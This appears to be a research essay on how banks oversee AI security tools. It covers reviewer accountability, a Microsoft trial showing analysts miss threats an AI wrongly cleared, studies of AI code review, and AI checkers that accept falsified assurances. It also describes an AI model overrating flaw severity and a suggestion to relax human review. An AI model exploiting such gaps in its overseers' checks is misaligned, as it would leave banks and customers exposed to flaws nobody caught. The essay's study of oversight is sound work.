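The officials objected that human oversight of individual outputs is inadequate to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as firms did before they used AI.

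The account-recovery case supports them. The bank had a competent engineer examine 39 outputs one at a time, but this did nothing about the code that the tool never read. A process that reviews only outputs has no step for questioning the scope of the scan. An executive responsible for the whole process would have to answer for which code went into the scanner, which candidate flaws the tool filtered out, and what happened to clean verdicts, and so would have a reason to put someone in charge of each.

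The case for a specific approval is strongest when the bank cannot undo the consequences. Holding an executive accountable after a theft does not return money that has left the country, and TSB's customers had endured months of disruption long before the PRA fined anyone. Requiring a person to approve the account-recovery feature before launch gives someone at least one chance to stop it. The FCA's September document, as Regulation Tomorrow summarises it, gives human approval for higher-risk actions as an example of a guardrail, and firms told the FCA that human oversight remains critical.

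The TSB case complicates both arguments because the bank had both kinds of control. Abarca's written responsibilities covered the design and management of the migration and the relationship with SABIS, which is probably as close as an executive can get to owning the whole process. The bank also formally decided whether to go ahead, shortly before a migration it could not reverse. Neither control worked, because nobody had sufficiently tested the claim that SABIS was ready.

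A bank could combine the two approaches, since the officials' reported position does not require it to abandon approvals. It could make one executive responsible for how it uses the scanner and require specific approval only for a few releases, such as changes to login and payments. The approver of those releases would need evidence that did not come from the tool. Asking a person to approve thousands of routine alert verdicts would add little, because nobody could gather that evidence for each one.

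### The reviewer who takes the blame

Any approval records someone's name, but that person may not be the one who should answer for the mistake. After the theft, investigators would find the security engineer's name on the triage and the release manager's on the sign-off. The executive who chose the scanner, set the launch date and decided how many reviewers to hire might not appear at all. At First American, an inexperienced new employee was responsible for fixing a serious flaw.

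Junior staff can also be personally liable in the UK, where the basic conduct rules cover almost everyone who works at a bank except those in support roles such as catering. One rule requires due skill, care and diligence, so an engineer who approved findings without reading them could break it.

The FCA's test of personal culpability gives the engineer some protection, because the conduct must have been deliberate or below what was reasonable in the circumstances, including the workload. An engineer with one eight-hour day to triage 39 weaknesses has about 12 minutes for each, and could fairly argue that nobody would have caught much more. The employer's disciplinary process might be stricter, because the managers who set the workload may also decide whether the engineer was careless.

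One reply is that the problem lies in how firms assign the job, and that a reviewer with clear authority and enough time would not be a scapegoat. In the account-recovery case, the reviewer would need authority to hold the release without asking the release manager, access to a record of what the tool had and had not read, and time to run a test on two phones. If someone more senior overruled the reviewer, the record would show that person's name and reasons, and that person would become responsible for the decision.

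Giving reviewers the authority to block a launch would remove much of the unfairness of holding them responsible for wrong findings, if they can use that authority in practice. A reviewer may be free on paper to block any launch but know that the last person who did so got a poor appraisal. A bank can check for this by counting how often reviewers blocked a launch in the past year and finding out what happened to them afterwards. If nobody has blocked any of a hundred launches, the software may have been excellent, but the reviewers may also have learned not to object.

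## Do human reviewers catch the AI's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI tool's errors, but they are much more likely to miss a real threat when the tool has labelled it harmless. In a randomised trial by Microsoft, security analysts who could see the AI's verdicts missed 46% of the threats it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the AI. Other experiments, on code review, patches and data checking, provide less direct evidence.

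### Two errors of automation bias

Automation bias covers errors of commission (acting on a machine's wrong advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because the machine raised no alarm). Engineers often catch errors of commission eventually, when they try to reproduce a reported flaw and can't. This check doesn't catch errors of omission, because nobody tries to reproduce a clean result.

Researchers disagree about how common automation bias is. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared 37 studies of people who used AI to analyse data. Many studies in this field found that people trusted the AI over their own judgement, but others found little or no sign of this. Findings also conflicted on whether experts were prone to it. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute much of the conflict to poorly described tasks and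 too little testing with the tools' intended users. A result from one task may therefore not hold for another.

### The Microsoft trial

Large organisations can receive hundreds or thousands of reports a week from staff who suspect that an email is phishing, a message designed to trick them into giving something away. Most of the emails turn out to be harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts them. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how the agent affects the analysts who check these reports. Bono works for Microsoft, but the 167 security analysts came from outside the company. Each had to classify 25 emails as malicious or not malicious, and chance decided which of three groups they joined:

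- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, and nobody mentioned AI to them.
- The aware group (56) saw the emails that the agent had flagged first, followed by those it had cleared. They could read the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but had no verdicts or explanations and did not know that an AI had sorted them.

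The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors for the analysts to catch. To create a false negative, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached an explanation that suited a harmless email. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation that the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

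Every analyst's queue contained one planted false negative and one planted false alarm. The agent's other 23 verdicts, on four malicious and 19 harmless emails, were correct. The aware group learned in advance that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its clean verdicts were correct. The second figure implied that about one of the 20 cleared emails in each queue was malicious, and the actual number was one.

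The analysts also had a financial reason to be careful. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email. Their pay depended on how they ranked on accuracy and speed combined. The top tenth received $85, while those who finished in good faith outside the top 30% received $35.

| The agent's verdict | What the analysts did | Aware group | Control group | Significant difference? |
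|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged a malicious email | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% | No |
| Correctly cleared a harmless email | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% | Yes |
| Wrongly flagged a harmless email | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% | No |
| Wrongly cleared a malicious email | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% | Yes |

The last row represents about 26 of the 56 aware analysts and 9 of the 52 in the control group. The numbers are small, but chance would very rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.001).

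The planted false negatives were about as difficult as the other malicious emails. Bono made them from the same malicious emails that the agent had flagged correctly for other analysts, and the control group missed about the same share of each (17% and 18%). The aware group missed 12% of malicious emails that carried a correct verdict and 46% of those that carried a wrong one. Some of that difference could be due to the order of the emails, because the cleared ones came last, when analysts may have been tired or in a hurry. The blind group could help separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the order, but the published error rates for planted emails cover only the other two groups.

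Analysts weren't good at recognising the agent's false alarms, but seeing its verdict did not make them measurably worse. Both groups called about half of these harmless emails malicious. The aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. That seems fair, although each analyst saw only one false alarm, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Analysts were much less careful with the agent's clean verdicts.

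### Where the gains came from

In the trial's headline results, analysts who used the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. They also scored 77% higher on F1, which combines the share of real threats found with the share of alarms that were real.

Both figures assume that analysts never look at the emails the agent has cleared, and that the agent makes no mistakes. Microsoft's product does close these emails without showing them to an analyst. In the trial, though, the aware group checked all 25 emails and was not significantly faster than the control group. Bono then calculated what would have happened if the group had skipped the cleared ones. If the agent finds 80% of threats, 80% of its alarms are real, and a fifth of emails are malicious, the speed gain falls to about 3.1 times. About 83% of that gain comes from skipping emails, and the rest comes from the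 verdicts and explanations.

The effect on missed threats is easier to see with whole queues. Ten analysts' queues contain 250 emails, of which 50 are malicious. The agent flags 40 of these 50 threats and misses ten. It also raises ten false alarms. Applying the rates from the trial gives these results:

| | With the agent, checking everything | Without the agent | With the agent, checking only flagged emails |
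|---|---|---|---|
| Emails an analyst reads | 250 | 250 | 50 |
| Threats found among the 40 the agent flagged | 35.2 | 32.8 | 35.2 |
| Threats found among the 10 it missed | 5.4 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Total threats found | 40.6 | 41.1 | 35.2 |
| Harmless emails called malicious | 32.0 | 71.3 | 5.4 |

Analysts who check everything find nearly as many threats with the agent as without it, but they find slightly more of the threats it flagged and about a third fewer of those it missed. Showing the agent's verdicts to a reviewer whom a bank employs to catch its misses therefore makes that job harder. The agent's main benefit is fewer false alarms, which fall by more than half even when analysts check everything.

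Bono argues that analysts should not review cleared emails because they mostly agree with the agent. Microsoft's product works this way, so the company has an interest in the conclusion. In the example, reading the other 200 emails uncovers about five more threats, or one for every 37 read. That may not be worth an analyst's time for phishing, where an organisation usually has other defences. But finding one real flaw for every 37 clean verdicts would be well worth the time when reviewing changes to a bank's login system.

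The planted errors may also make reviewers look better than they would be in practice. The emails an AI agent actually misses are probably the more convincing ones, which are likely to fool people too, so analysts working without the agent might miss more than 17% of them.

### When deferring to the tool makes sense

The aware analysts who accepted wrong verdicts may not have been careless. Without the agent, analysts would call about 75 of the 200 cleared emails malicious, but only about eight of those 75 would be real threats, so an analyst who suspects a cleared email is right only about one time in nine.

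Under the trial's points system, it usually paid to defer. Calling such an email malicious would earn an average of 0.44 points, compared with 0.89 for calling it harmless. Flagging it would become the better choice only if finding a threat were worth more than eight times as much as correctly clearing a harmless email, and the trial made it worth four times as much. (A strong suspicion would be right more often than an average one, so it could still be worth acting on.)

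The balance is different for the account-recovery feature. Following up a mistaken suspicion about session expiry takes a specialist a couple of hours, but customers could lose their savings if the flaw is missed. Someone who has spent months triaging routine alerts may have reasonably learned that the tool's clean verdicts are usually right, but relying on those verdicts out of habit would be dangerous when reviewing a login system.

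### Reviewers look where the AI points

Even when an AI tool never declares code free of problems, it can also cause reviewers to miss some by drawing their attention to the ones it found. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an AI-generated review to start from, and researchers recorded more than 50 hours of their work. The developers considered most of the issues the AI reported valid, and they tended to focus on the code it had mentioned rather than look for problems elsewhere.

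*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same experiment. Developers who had the AI's review found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. They did not save time or feel more confident.

In the account-recovery case, the security engineer had 39 reported weaknesses to check, none of them in the older session service. Today's models are much better at finding serious flaws than those of 2024, so a current AI review would probably help developers find more of them. It could still draw attention away from any flaws it missed.

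Developers may not mind an AI assistant steering their code reviews. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar with two versions of an assistant. One presented a complete review at the start, and the other answered questions when asked. Developers generally preferred the complete review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This result is about which version they preferred, not how many errors they caught. A bank that chose between the two designs based on staff preference could end up with the one that steers reviewers more.

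People who write software with AI often don't check the code's security unless prompted. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught security problems that nobody had mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code took a user's identity from the incoming request instead of a secure session store, so an attacker could pose as anyone. The other asked the AI about further concerns, and it listed some. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code with unaddressed flaws. The participants were not formal reviewers, and no group worked without AI, so the study cannot show that the assistant made them less careful. But the identity flaw is like the session flaw in that the reader has to notice a missing check.

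Human reviewers also make mistakes when they work without AI, so the alternative to AI-assisted review is imperfect too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. The mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. Reviewers and automated tests missed it for another 16 years, until Anthropic's model found it. This single example doesn't give a miss rate. In the Microsoft trial, analysts without the agent missed about one malicious email in six and wrongly flagged about a third of the ordinary harmless ones.

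### Some errors are much harder to see

How often a reviewer catches an error depends heavily on what it takes to recognise it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

Participants caught 82% of simple errors in a number, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of errors in which the number came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for which figures counted, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Every participant saw AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much of the difficulty came from the AI and how much from the task.

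Some errors in security findings are easier to catch than others. An engineer can spot a wrong line number by checking the file. The wrong verdict on session expiry was harder to catch because a reviewer had to know what a password reset should do and which service controlled the other sessions.

Beck and colleagues also tested several conditions that might affect how carefully people check:

- Half of the participants could win a bonus for accuracy. It made no meaningful difference.
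- Half saw three wrong suggestions at the start. This did not make them noticeably more alert to later errors.
- Half had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer wrong ones. Their overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct ones.

The last result matters for the design of a bank's review screen. If reviewers can agree with a clean verdict in one click but must provide a written explanation and a test log to disagree, some will probably agree more often than they should. However, the participants were online workers paid £1.95 for a short task, and a security engineer whose job depends on the result may behave differently.

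### Do better explanations help?

A reviewer might catch more errors if the tool explained its reasoning better. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026). A conventional scanner found the flaws, and a language model only explained them. In the older version, the model wrote its explanation from the scanner's output and a snippet of code, while in the redesigned version it had to consult the rest of the program and the rule that had triggered the finding.

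Twenty-four participants used both versions to decide which findings were real, judging a different set of five with each. Their average accuracy was 0.46 with the older version and 0.53 with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each set contained two or three real flaws, so someone who guessed would be right about half the time. These scores counted "unsure" as wrong; excluding those answers raised average accuracy to 0.56 and 0.63.

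Johnson and colleagues call the accuracy result uninformative. Participants had 15 minutes for each set of five findings and typically reached two or three, so they made only 124 of a possible 240 decisions. Accuracy also differed more between the two sets of findings (0.41 and 0.64) than between the two versions. Fourteen participants had never used this kind of scanner, so professional reviewers might do better.

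The explanations may have helped more with repairs. Participants proposed a correct fix for 19% of the real flaws with the older version and 41% with the new one. That improvement would be useful, but it fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069). An explanation that follows the data through the code could plausibly help developers with repairs even if it doesn't help them decide whether the flaw is real, because it shows them where to make a change.

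Both versions used AI, so this experiment can't show whether AI explanations are better than none. Johnson and colleagues also report an earlier comparison in which 20 students and professionals judged findings from screenshots, using either an AI prototype or a conventional tool. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but 13 of the 20 preferred the prototype, and they rated its explanations as clearer. The prototype sometimes explained false positives as real flaws.

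The explanations in the Microsoft trial may even have misled reviewers. Each planted false negative came with a plausible account of why the email was harmless, but the trial did not test verdicts without explanations for comparison.

In interviews, 20 of the 24 participants in the newer experiment wanted a developer to make the final judgement. Some said they needed to understand their own code, or would have to answer for it. These are good reasons to let people make the decision, but they are not evidence that people would decide correctly.

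### Distrusting the AI

Some reviewers have the opposite bias and reject AI output because an AI produced it. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals. Each participant chose the better of two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. AI models had written all eight patches, but the researchers then told participants that a human had written one patch in each pair and an AI the other, and let them reconsider their choices.

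Of the 125 participants, 93 gave valid responses. They switched to the other patch 6.5% of the time when told that the one they had chosen was human-made, and 17.2% of the time when told that it was AI-made. The students accounted for the whole difference. The 14 professionals switched in two of 28 cases under each label, but they are too few to show that professionals in general have no bias against AI-made patches.

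The experiment can't show whether distrust helps people catch bad patches, because all eight patches worked. They had passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked that they fixed the flaws without changing how the program otherwise behaved, so a participant who switched because of the label was rejecting a good patch.

When explaining their choices, the professionals mentioned security in 27% of their answers, compared with 49% for the students. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took the patches' security for granted because they knew both had passed tests. The second developer in the account-recovery case could easily make the same assumption and check whether a patch is neat and readable, but not whether it blocks every way to reach the flaw.

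In the greenhouse-gas experiment, where some of the AI's suggestions were wrong, Beck and colleagues found that participants who were sceptical of AI overlooked fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers had data on attitudes for fewer than half of the participants. Scepticism seems more useful when it leads reviewers to check suggestions than when it only leads them to reject them. A bank would need to know how often its sceptical reviewers were right before relying on them.

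### Why agreement is not error detection

Vendors' figures on how often experts agree with their tools do not measure how often reviewers catch the tools' errors. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that professional security contractors had reviewed 198 of Claude Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports, agreeing exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and coming within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues used these figures to suggest that the model had found thousands of other serious flaws, and added that Anthropic might eventually have to relax its requirement for human review.

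Later figures were less favourable. By May, reviewers had checked a larger group of flaws rated high or critical, and about 31% of the real ones deserved a lower rating. The April and May samples may have contained different kinds of flaw, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the May figure suggests that the April result was not a good enough reason for a bank to stop checking severity ratings.

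Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that Echo, a software security company, analysed 27 Claude Mythos findings listed in the public CVE catalogue. The model's severity rating was too high for 13 and too low for one. Only one of its eight critical ratings held up.

The maintainers of Temporal Server scored one of these flaws 2.3 out of ten. An attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it, which the model had apparently not taken into account. For another flaw, in the storage software MinIO, the model rated the severity critical, an outside security firm rated it high, and MinIO rated it medium. A study that counted ratings within one level as agreement would have recorded the model and the firm as agreeing, even though MinIO, which knew the software best, rated the flaw two levels lower than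 the model did.

High agreement can mean that the tool is right, that the reviewers make the same mistakes, or that they copy its answers. The April figure would be less impressive if the contractors had seen Claude's rating before choosing their own. Measuring error detection requires knowing the correct answers and counting how often reviewers object when the tool is wrong.

Agreement with the agent can be a misleading measure of review, because a reviewer who approved everything would score 100% and catch none of the agent's errors. The Microsoft trial, where the correct answers were known, illustrates the problem. Across the 200 cleared emails in ten queues, the aware group would agree with the agent on 168, or 84%. The control group, who never saw its verdicts, would reach the same answer on about 125, or 63%. But the aware group would let through 4.6 of the ten threats the agent missed,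 compared with 1.7 for the control group. A manager who tracked only agreement would probably still think the aware group was working better with the tool.

### Applying the results to architecture review

None of these experiments covered architecture review, and none was designed to test bank staff. The closest evidence is JPMorganChase's test of Auspex, its threat-modelling tool, but the bank did not plant errors or have a second group work without the tool. The test therefore can't show whether the bank's experts would have noticed if the tool had wrongly reported no problems.

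Applying the phishing results to architecture findings is therefore an assumption, and architecture reviewers could do worse or better than the phishing analysts. The analysts in the Microsoft trial had nearly everything they needed in one folder, including the email's text, links and attachments. A specialist checking session expiry would first have to discover that an older service controlled some of the sessions, a fact that would not be in the tool's explanation. But an architecture reviewer may already know the system and can spend hours on a single verdict. The reviewer would also see far fewer clean verdicts than a phishing analyst, and so would have less reason to hurry through them.

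Suppose the rates did carry over, and 100 banks each had a wrong "no issue" verdict like the one on session expiry. With one specialist at each bank, about 46 would miss the flaw if they read the verdict before checking the feature, compared with about 17 if they checked it without seeing the verdict. Nobody at the bank in the account-recovery case checked session expiry at all. If the other 99 banks did the same, all 100 flaws would go live.

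## Which ways of organising review work, and can they keep up?

AI tools produce findings faster than people can check them, so reviewers can keep up only if fewer findings reach them. The most practical way to achieve this is to require a working demonstration of each reported flaw, but that doesn't help when the AI reports no flaws. For those cases, the most promising design is to have a specialist test the system before seeing the AI's conclusion, although most of the evidence for working in this order comes from outside security.

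### The UK government's trial

In 2026 the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly hackathons in which teams used frontier models to scan the government's public code. They recorded 407 findings across nine organisations in a month and spent £13,000 on model use, according to the UK government. Some were critical weaknesses that could let an attacker bypass a login or run code on a government system. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

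One team ran each code repository through six AI agents, called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each agent read and challenged the previous one's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. Escalation was manual, with a team member checking every line, reconfirming that the weakness was exposed, and dealing with the false positives.

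Another team first ran conventional scanners and combined the results in a ranked list. A model treated the list as leads and read the source code itself. Other agents then tried to link separate findings into one attack, which can catch minor flaws that add up to a serious one. A last stage checked whether each finding was viable.

The government's main lesson about workload was that agents produce candidate findings far faster than people can validate them. Badly scoped runs waste money on unimportant code, and weak filtering leaves the work to security teams that are already stretched.

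The £13,000 comes to about £32 per finding, but not per real, unknown flaw, because some of the 407 findings were already known and under control, and the government published no false-positive rate. It didn't publish reviewer hours either, but if triage took an hour per finding and an engineer cost £50 an hour, checking all 407 would cost about £20,000, more than the £13,000 spent on the models. The trial can't show whether the six-agent design worked better than the scanner-based one, how many flaws either missed, or whether the teams could have kept up for a year.

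### How much extra checking AI creates

A penetration-testing experiment gives a better idea of the extra review work. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), testers who could use a language model produced 173% more accepted findings than those who could not. Experts accepted a similar share of candidates from both groups, but they had to judge about three times as many from the testers with the model (411, against 139). The model cost about 5% of what the testers were paid.

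Maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the web, have a heavier load of bad reports. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team published 15 vulnerabilities between July and mid-October and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Ruling out an AI-written report of a crash that does not reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug.

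Well-written vulnerability reports used to come mostly from careful people, according to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of the field. Now anyone can generate a well-structured report, so reviewers can no longer rely on the quality of the writing and have to check whether the reported flaw exists.

### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

Under this design, a reviewer examines the feature and records a verdict before opening the AI's verdict. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they make people think when they might otherwise accept an answer.

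The closest evidence from security is the Microsoft phishing trial (Bono). Analysts who never saw the agent's verdicts missed far fewer of the threats it had wrongly cleared than analysts who saw the verdicts. But the trial did not test having analysts judge first and see the verdict afterwards, which is probably what a bank would want.

A pathology experiment suggests that some reviewers would abandon a correct answer if the AI disagreed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that AI generally improved diagnoses, but that wrong advice led participants to drop a correct first judgement at a rate of 7%. A bank could guard against this by recording the reviewer's first judgement and requiring a test result before anyone changes it.

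Results from other fields are mixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment on forcing functions with 199 participants. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises its finding that people relied on the AI less when asked to consider why it might be wrong than when given ordinary explanations. Stricter versions led to better decisions, but people found them less pleasant to use. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing functions failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

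Forcing functions can also use up scarce time, become a formality or make people cling to their first mistake, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a compulsory text box. Adding the box without extending an impossible deadline may leave them less time to think about the most important cases.

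Judging first would add little work in the account-recovery case. If a login specialist is going to spend two hours testing session expiry anyway, the bank only has to hide the "no issue" verdict until the test is over. Judging first suits the 39 reported weaknesses less well, because an engineer has to be told what a weakness is before assessing it. The bank could still hide the tool's severity rating for each weakness until the engineer has chosen one.

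### Requiring proof

Before PHP's security team gives a verdict on a report, one of its members reads it, tries to reproduce the problem and checks it against the team's policy. The team uses AI to validate reports and group duplicates, but Daubois says a person makes every decision.

Other organisations have made similar changes. In May 2026 GitHub, which hosts software projects, revised its reward programme for reported flaws to discourage low-effort and AI-generated reports, and suggested that people include proofs of concept. *Ulysses* (2026), which describes this change, estimates from a sample of published security advisories that roughly half lacked proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

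AI can also produce the proof, which saves reviewers more time. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) describes ReproCue, a system that turns AI bug reports into programs that trigger the reported bugs. The researchers found that these programs made reports easier to assess and act on. But they sent maintainers only the reports for which ReproCue had succeeded, so they could not compare how maintainers handled reports with and without proof.

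*Antiproof* (2026) goes further by using software to check the proof. A checking program sets a challenge that only a working attack should be able to complete, and an AI agent attempts it in a copy of the target system. People review the checking program once per type of attack and the copy once per configuration, instead of reviewing every candidate flaw.

Failing to prove a finding does not show that it is wrong, so a bank that closed every unproven finding would create false negatives of its own. Reviewers also can't demand proof of a clean verdict in the same way, because there is no flaw to trigger. The nearest equivalent is a test that would fail if the verdict were wrong. For session expiry, the bank could automate the two-phone test, have a specialist review the automated version, and then run it before every release with almost no effort.

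### Planting errors to measure reviewers

A bank can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding deliberately wrong findings, such as a false "no issue" verdict, to the real ones they review. Bono used this method in security work, on phishing verdicts. It may not make reviewers any better at catching errors. In the greenhouse-gas experiment, showing people wrong suggestions at the start did not make them noticeably more alert later.

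Suppose a bank plants 60 errors over a year and its reviewers catch 42. The catch rate p is 42/60, or 70%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where n is 60 and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives a range of 57% to 80%.

The bank could claim that its reviewers caught 42 of 60 planted errors and probably catch more than half of errors like these. This result would not support a claim that they catch at least 70%, because the true rate might be as low as 57%. The bank would need roughly 320 planted errors to narrow the margin of error to about five percentage points either way.

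The overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. The 60 errors might divide like this:

| Planted error | Number | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity rating too high | 30 | 27 | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| Wrong "no issue" verdict | 30 | 15 | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| All | 60 | 42 | 70% | 57% to 80% |

This bank's reviewers are good at correcting exaggerated ratings but miss half of the clean verdicts that are wrong. The bank could raise its overall catch rate to 80% next year just by planting more exaggerated ratings, so it should report the rate for each type of error separately.

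A real improvement can be hard to distinguish from chance. If the bank redesigned its review process and then caught 50 of 60 similar errors, the rate would rise from 70% to 83%. If the redesign had no effect, a difference that large would still occur about one time in twelve.

The interval accounts only for chance variation and assumes that each catch is independent. If three people reviewed 20 errors each, one careless reviewer could shift the result considerably, and the true uncertainty would be greater than the interval shows. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than the tool's own. The bank should also count how many correct findings its reviewers reject, since someone who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors.

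Planting errors mainly takes up the time of the expert who writes believable ones. Someone must also keep a list of the errors and withdraw each one before it affects a decision. Otherwise, a planted "no issue" verdict could help get a faulty feature released.

### Sampling what the tool cleared

Testing a random sample of cleared items can reveal the tool's own errors, which planting cannot do. But even if a specialist tests 60 cleared items and finds nothing wrong, the tool could still be wrong on about 5% of the items it clears. At a bank where the tool clears 2,000 items a quarter, that could mean up to about 100 missed flaws.

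Candidate flaws that an AI filter has rejected are also worth sampling. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether cheaper models can rediscover known flaws, put each candidate through up to three rounds of AI triage, and another model made the final decision if there was more than one round. The full process rejected 645 candidates that one or two rounds would have kept. An AI judge found that 70 of them, about one in nine, closely matched real flaws, and another 28 matched partly. Most vendors' tools probably don't show customers the rejected candidates, so a bank would have to ask for them.

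### Two independent reviewers

None of the security experiments discussed so far compared one reviewer with two, so the benefit of a second reviewer has to be estimated. With the rates in the table above, two reviewers would both miss 1% of the exaggerated ratings and 25% of the wrong clean verdicts, or 13% overall. Squaring a single reviewer's overall miss rate of 30% gives 9% (0.3 × 0.3), which is too optimistic if some errors are harder to catch than others.

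Even the 13% figure holds only if the reviewers work separately. If both first read the same persuasive explanation, they are more likely to make the same mistake, so it makes sense for at least one of them to judge before seeing the AI's verdict. Because a bank would be paying twice for each review, it also makes sense to reserve this design for features such as login and payments.

### Can a second AI check the first?

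Using a second AI to filter findings is cheap and can greatly reduce what people have to read. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), an AI auditing tool called Creed produced about eight findings for each known vulnerability it discovered. Passing its output through another AI system cut that to 2.8. Some of the findings that matched no known vulnerability were real flaws that the researchers had not expected. The risk is that a stricter filter also discards real flaws, as the rejected candidates in *HoF-Bench* show.

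A checker may also believe reassuring claims too easily. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how language models treat the output of a conventional code analyser. Liu and Gao collected 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and its repaired version, and asked models to judge whether functions were safe. The models had the code and, in most conditions, notes about which safety checks were present. Liu and Gao falsified some of these notes. Some gave a false assurance that a missing check existed, sometimes citing a line that contained no such check. Others gave a false alarm that an existing check was missing.

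The study covered eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Liu and Gao later tested seven models, four of which lost between 13 and 19 percentage points.

False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration. For deepseek-chat, they raised accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. Similarly, in the Microsoft trial, seeing the agent's verdicts made analysts much more likely to miss a threat the agent had wrongly cleared, but not measurably more likely to accept a false alarm.

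The model could often have caught the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim in a separate step, it refuted 76% of them, almost the same share as for false alarms. They then told the auditing model which claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's rate rose from 78% to 84%, but this could be due to chance. The separate step doubled the number of model calls.

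Telling the model to be careful was less reliable. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, and chance could explain the smaller gain. Having the model judge the code before it saw the notes gained only about five points against false assurances.

All the models came from four Chinese companies, and stronger models might accept fewer false assurances. The models also judged single functions, and the code they were given contained the evidence against a false assurance. In the account-recovery case, that evidence was in the older session service, which a second AI given the same files could not have read either. A bank that uses an AI checker should therefore have it verify clean verdicts as separate claims and give it access to files that the first tool did not read.

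### How little time PHP users had

In October 2026, users of PHP had to install emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how researchers found the flaws and how news of them leaked. The times below are in UTC. The attack times come mainly from Amazon's account, reproduced in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

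- 11 August: A researcher at the security firm Calif, working in an AI-assisted audit programme, reported that one flaw allowed a full takeover. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day.
- 17 October: Someone tried to exploit the flaws against one of Amazon's decoy servers.
- 20 October, about 15:00: The flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, two days before the planned release of the fixes.
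- 21 October, about 02:00: The first of several example attacks appeared. Further attempts followed over the next six hours.
- 21 October, 14:00: The fixes were due, and PHP released them that day.

PHP's developers had ten weeks to work on the repair, but everyone else had no time to prepare because attackers were trying to use the flaws before the fixes existed. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed (InfoQ, 2026, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*). An accurate inventory of systems would have saved them more time than a faster approval process.

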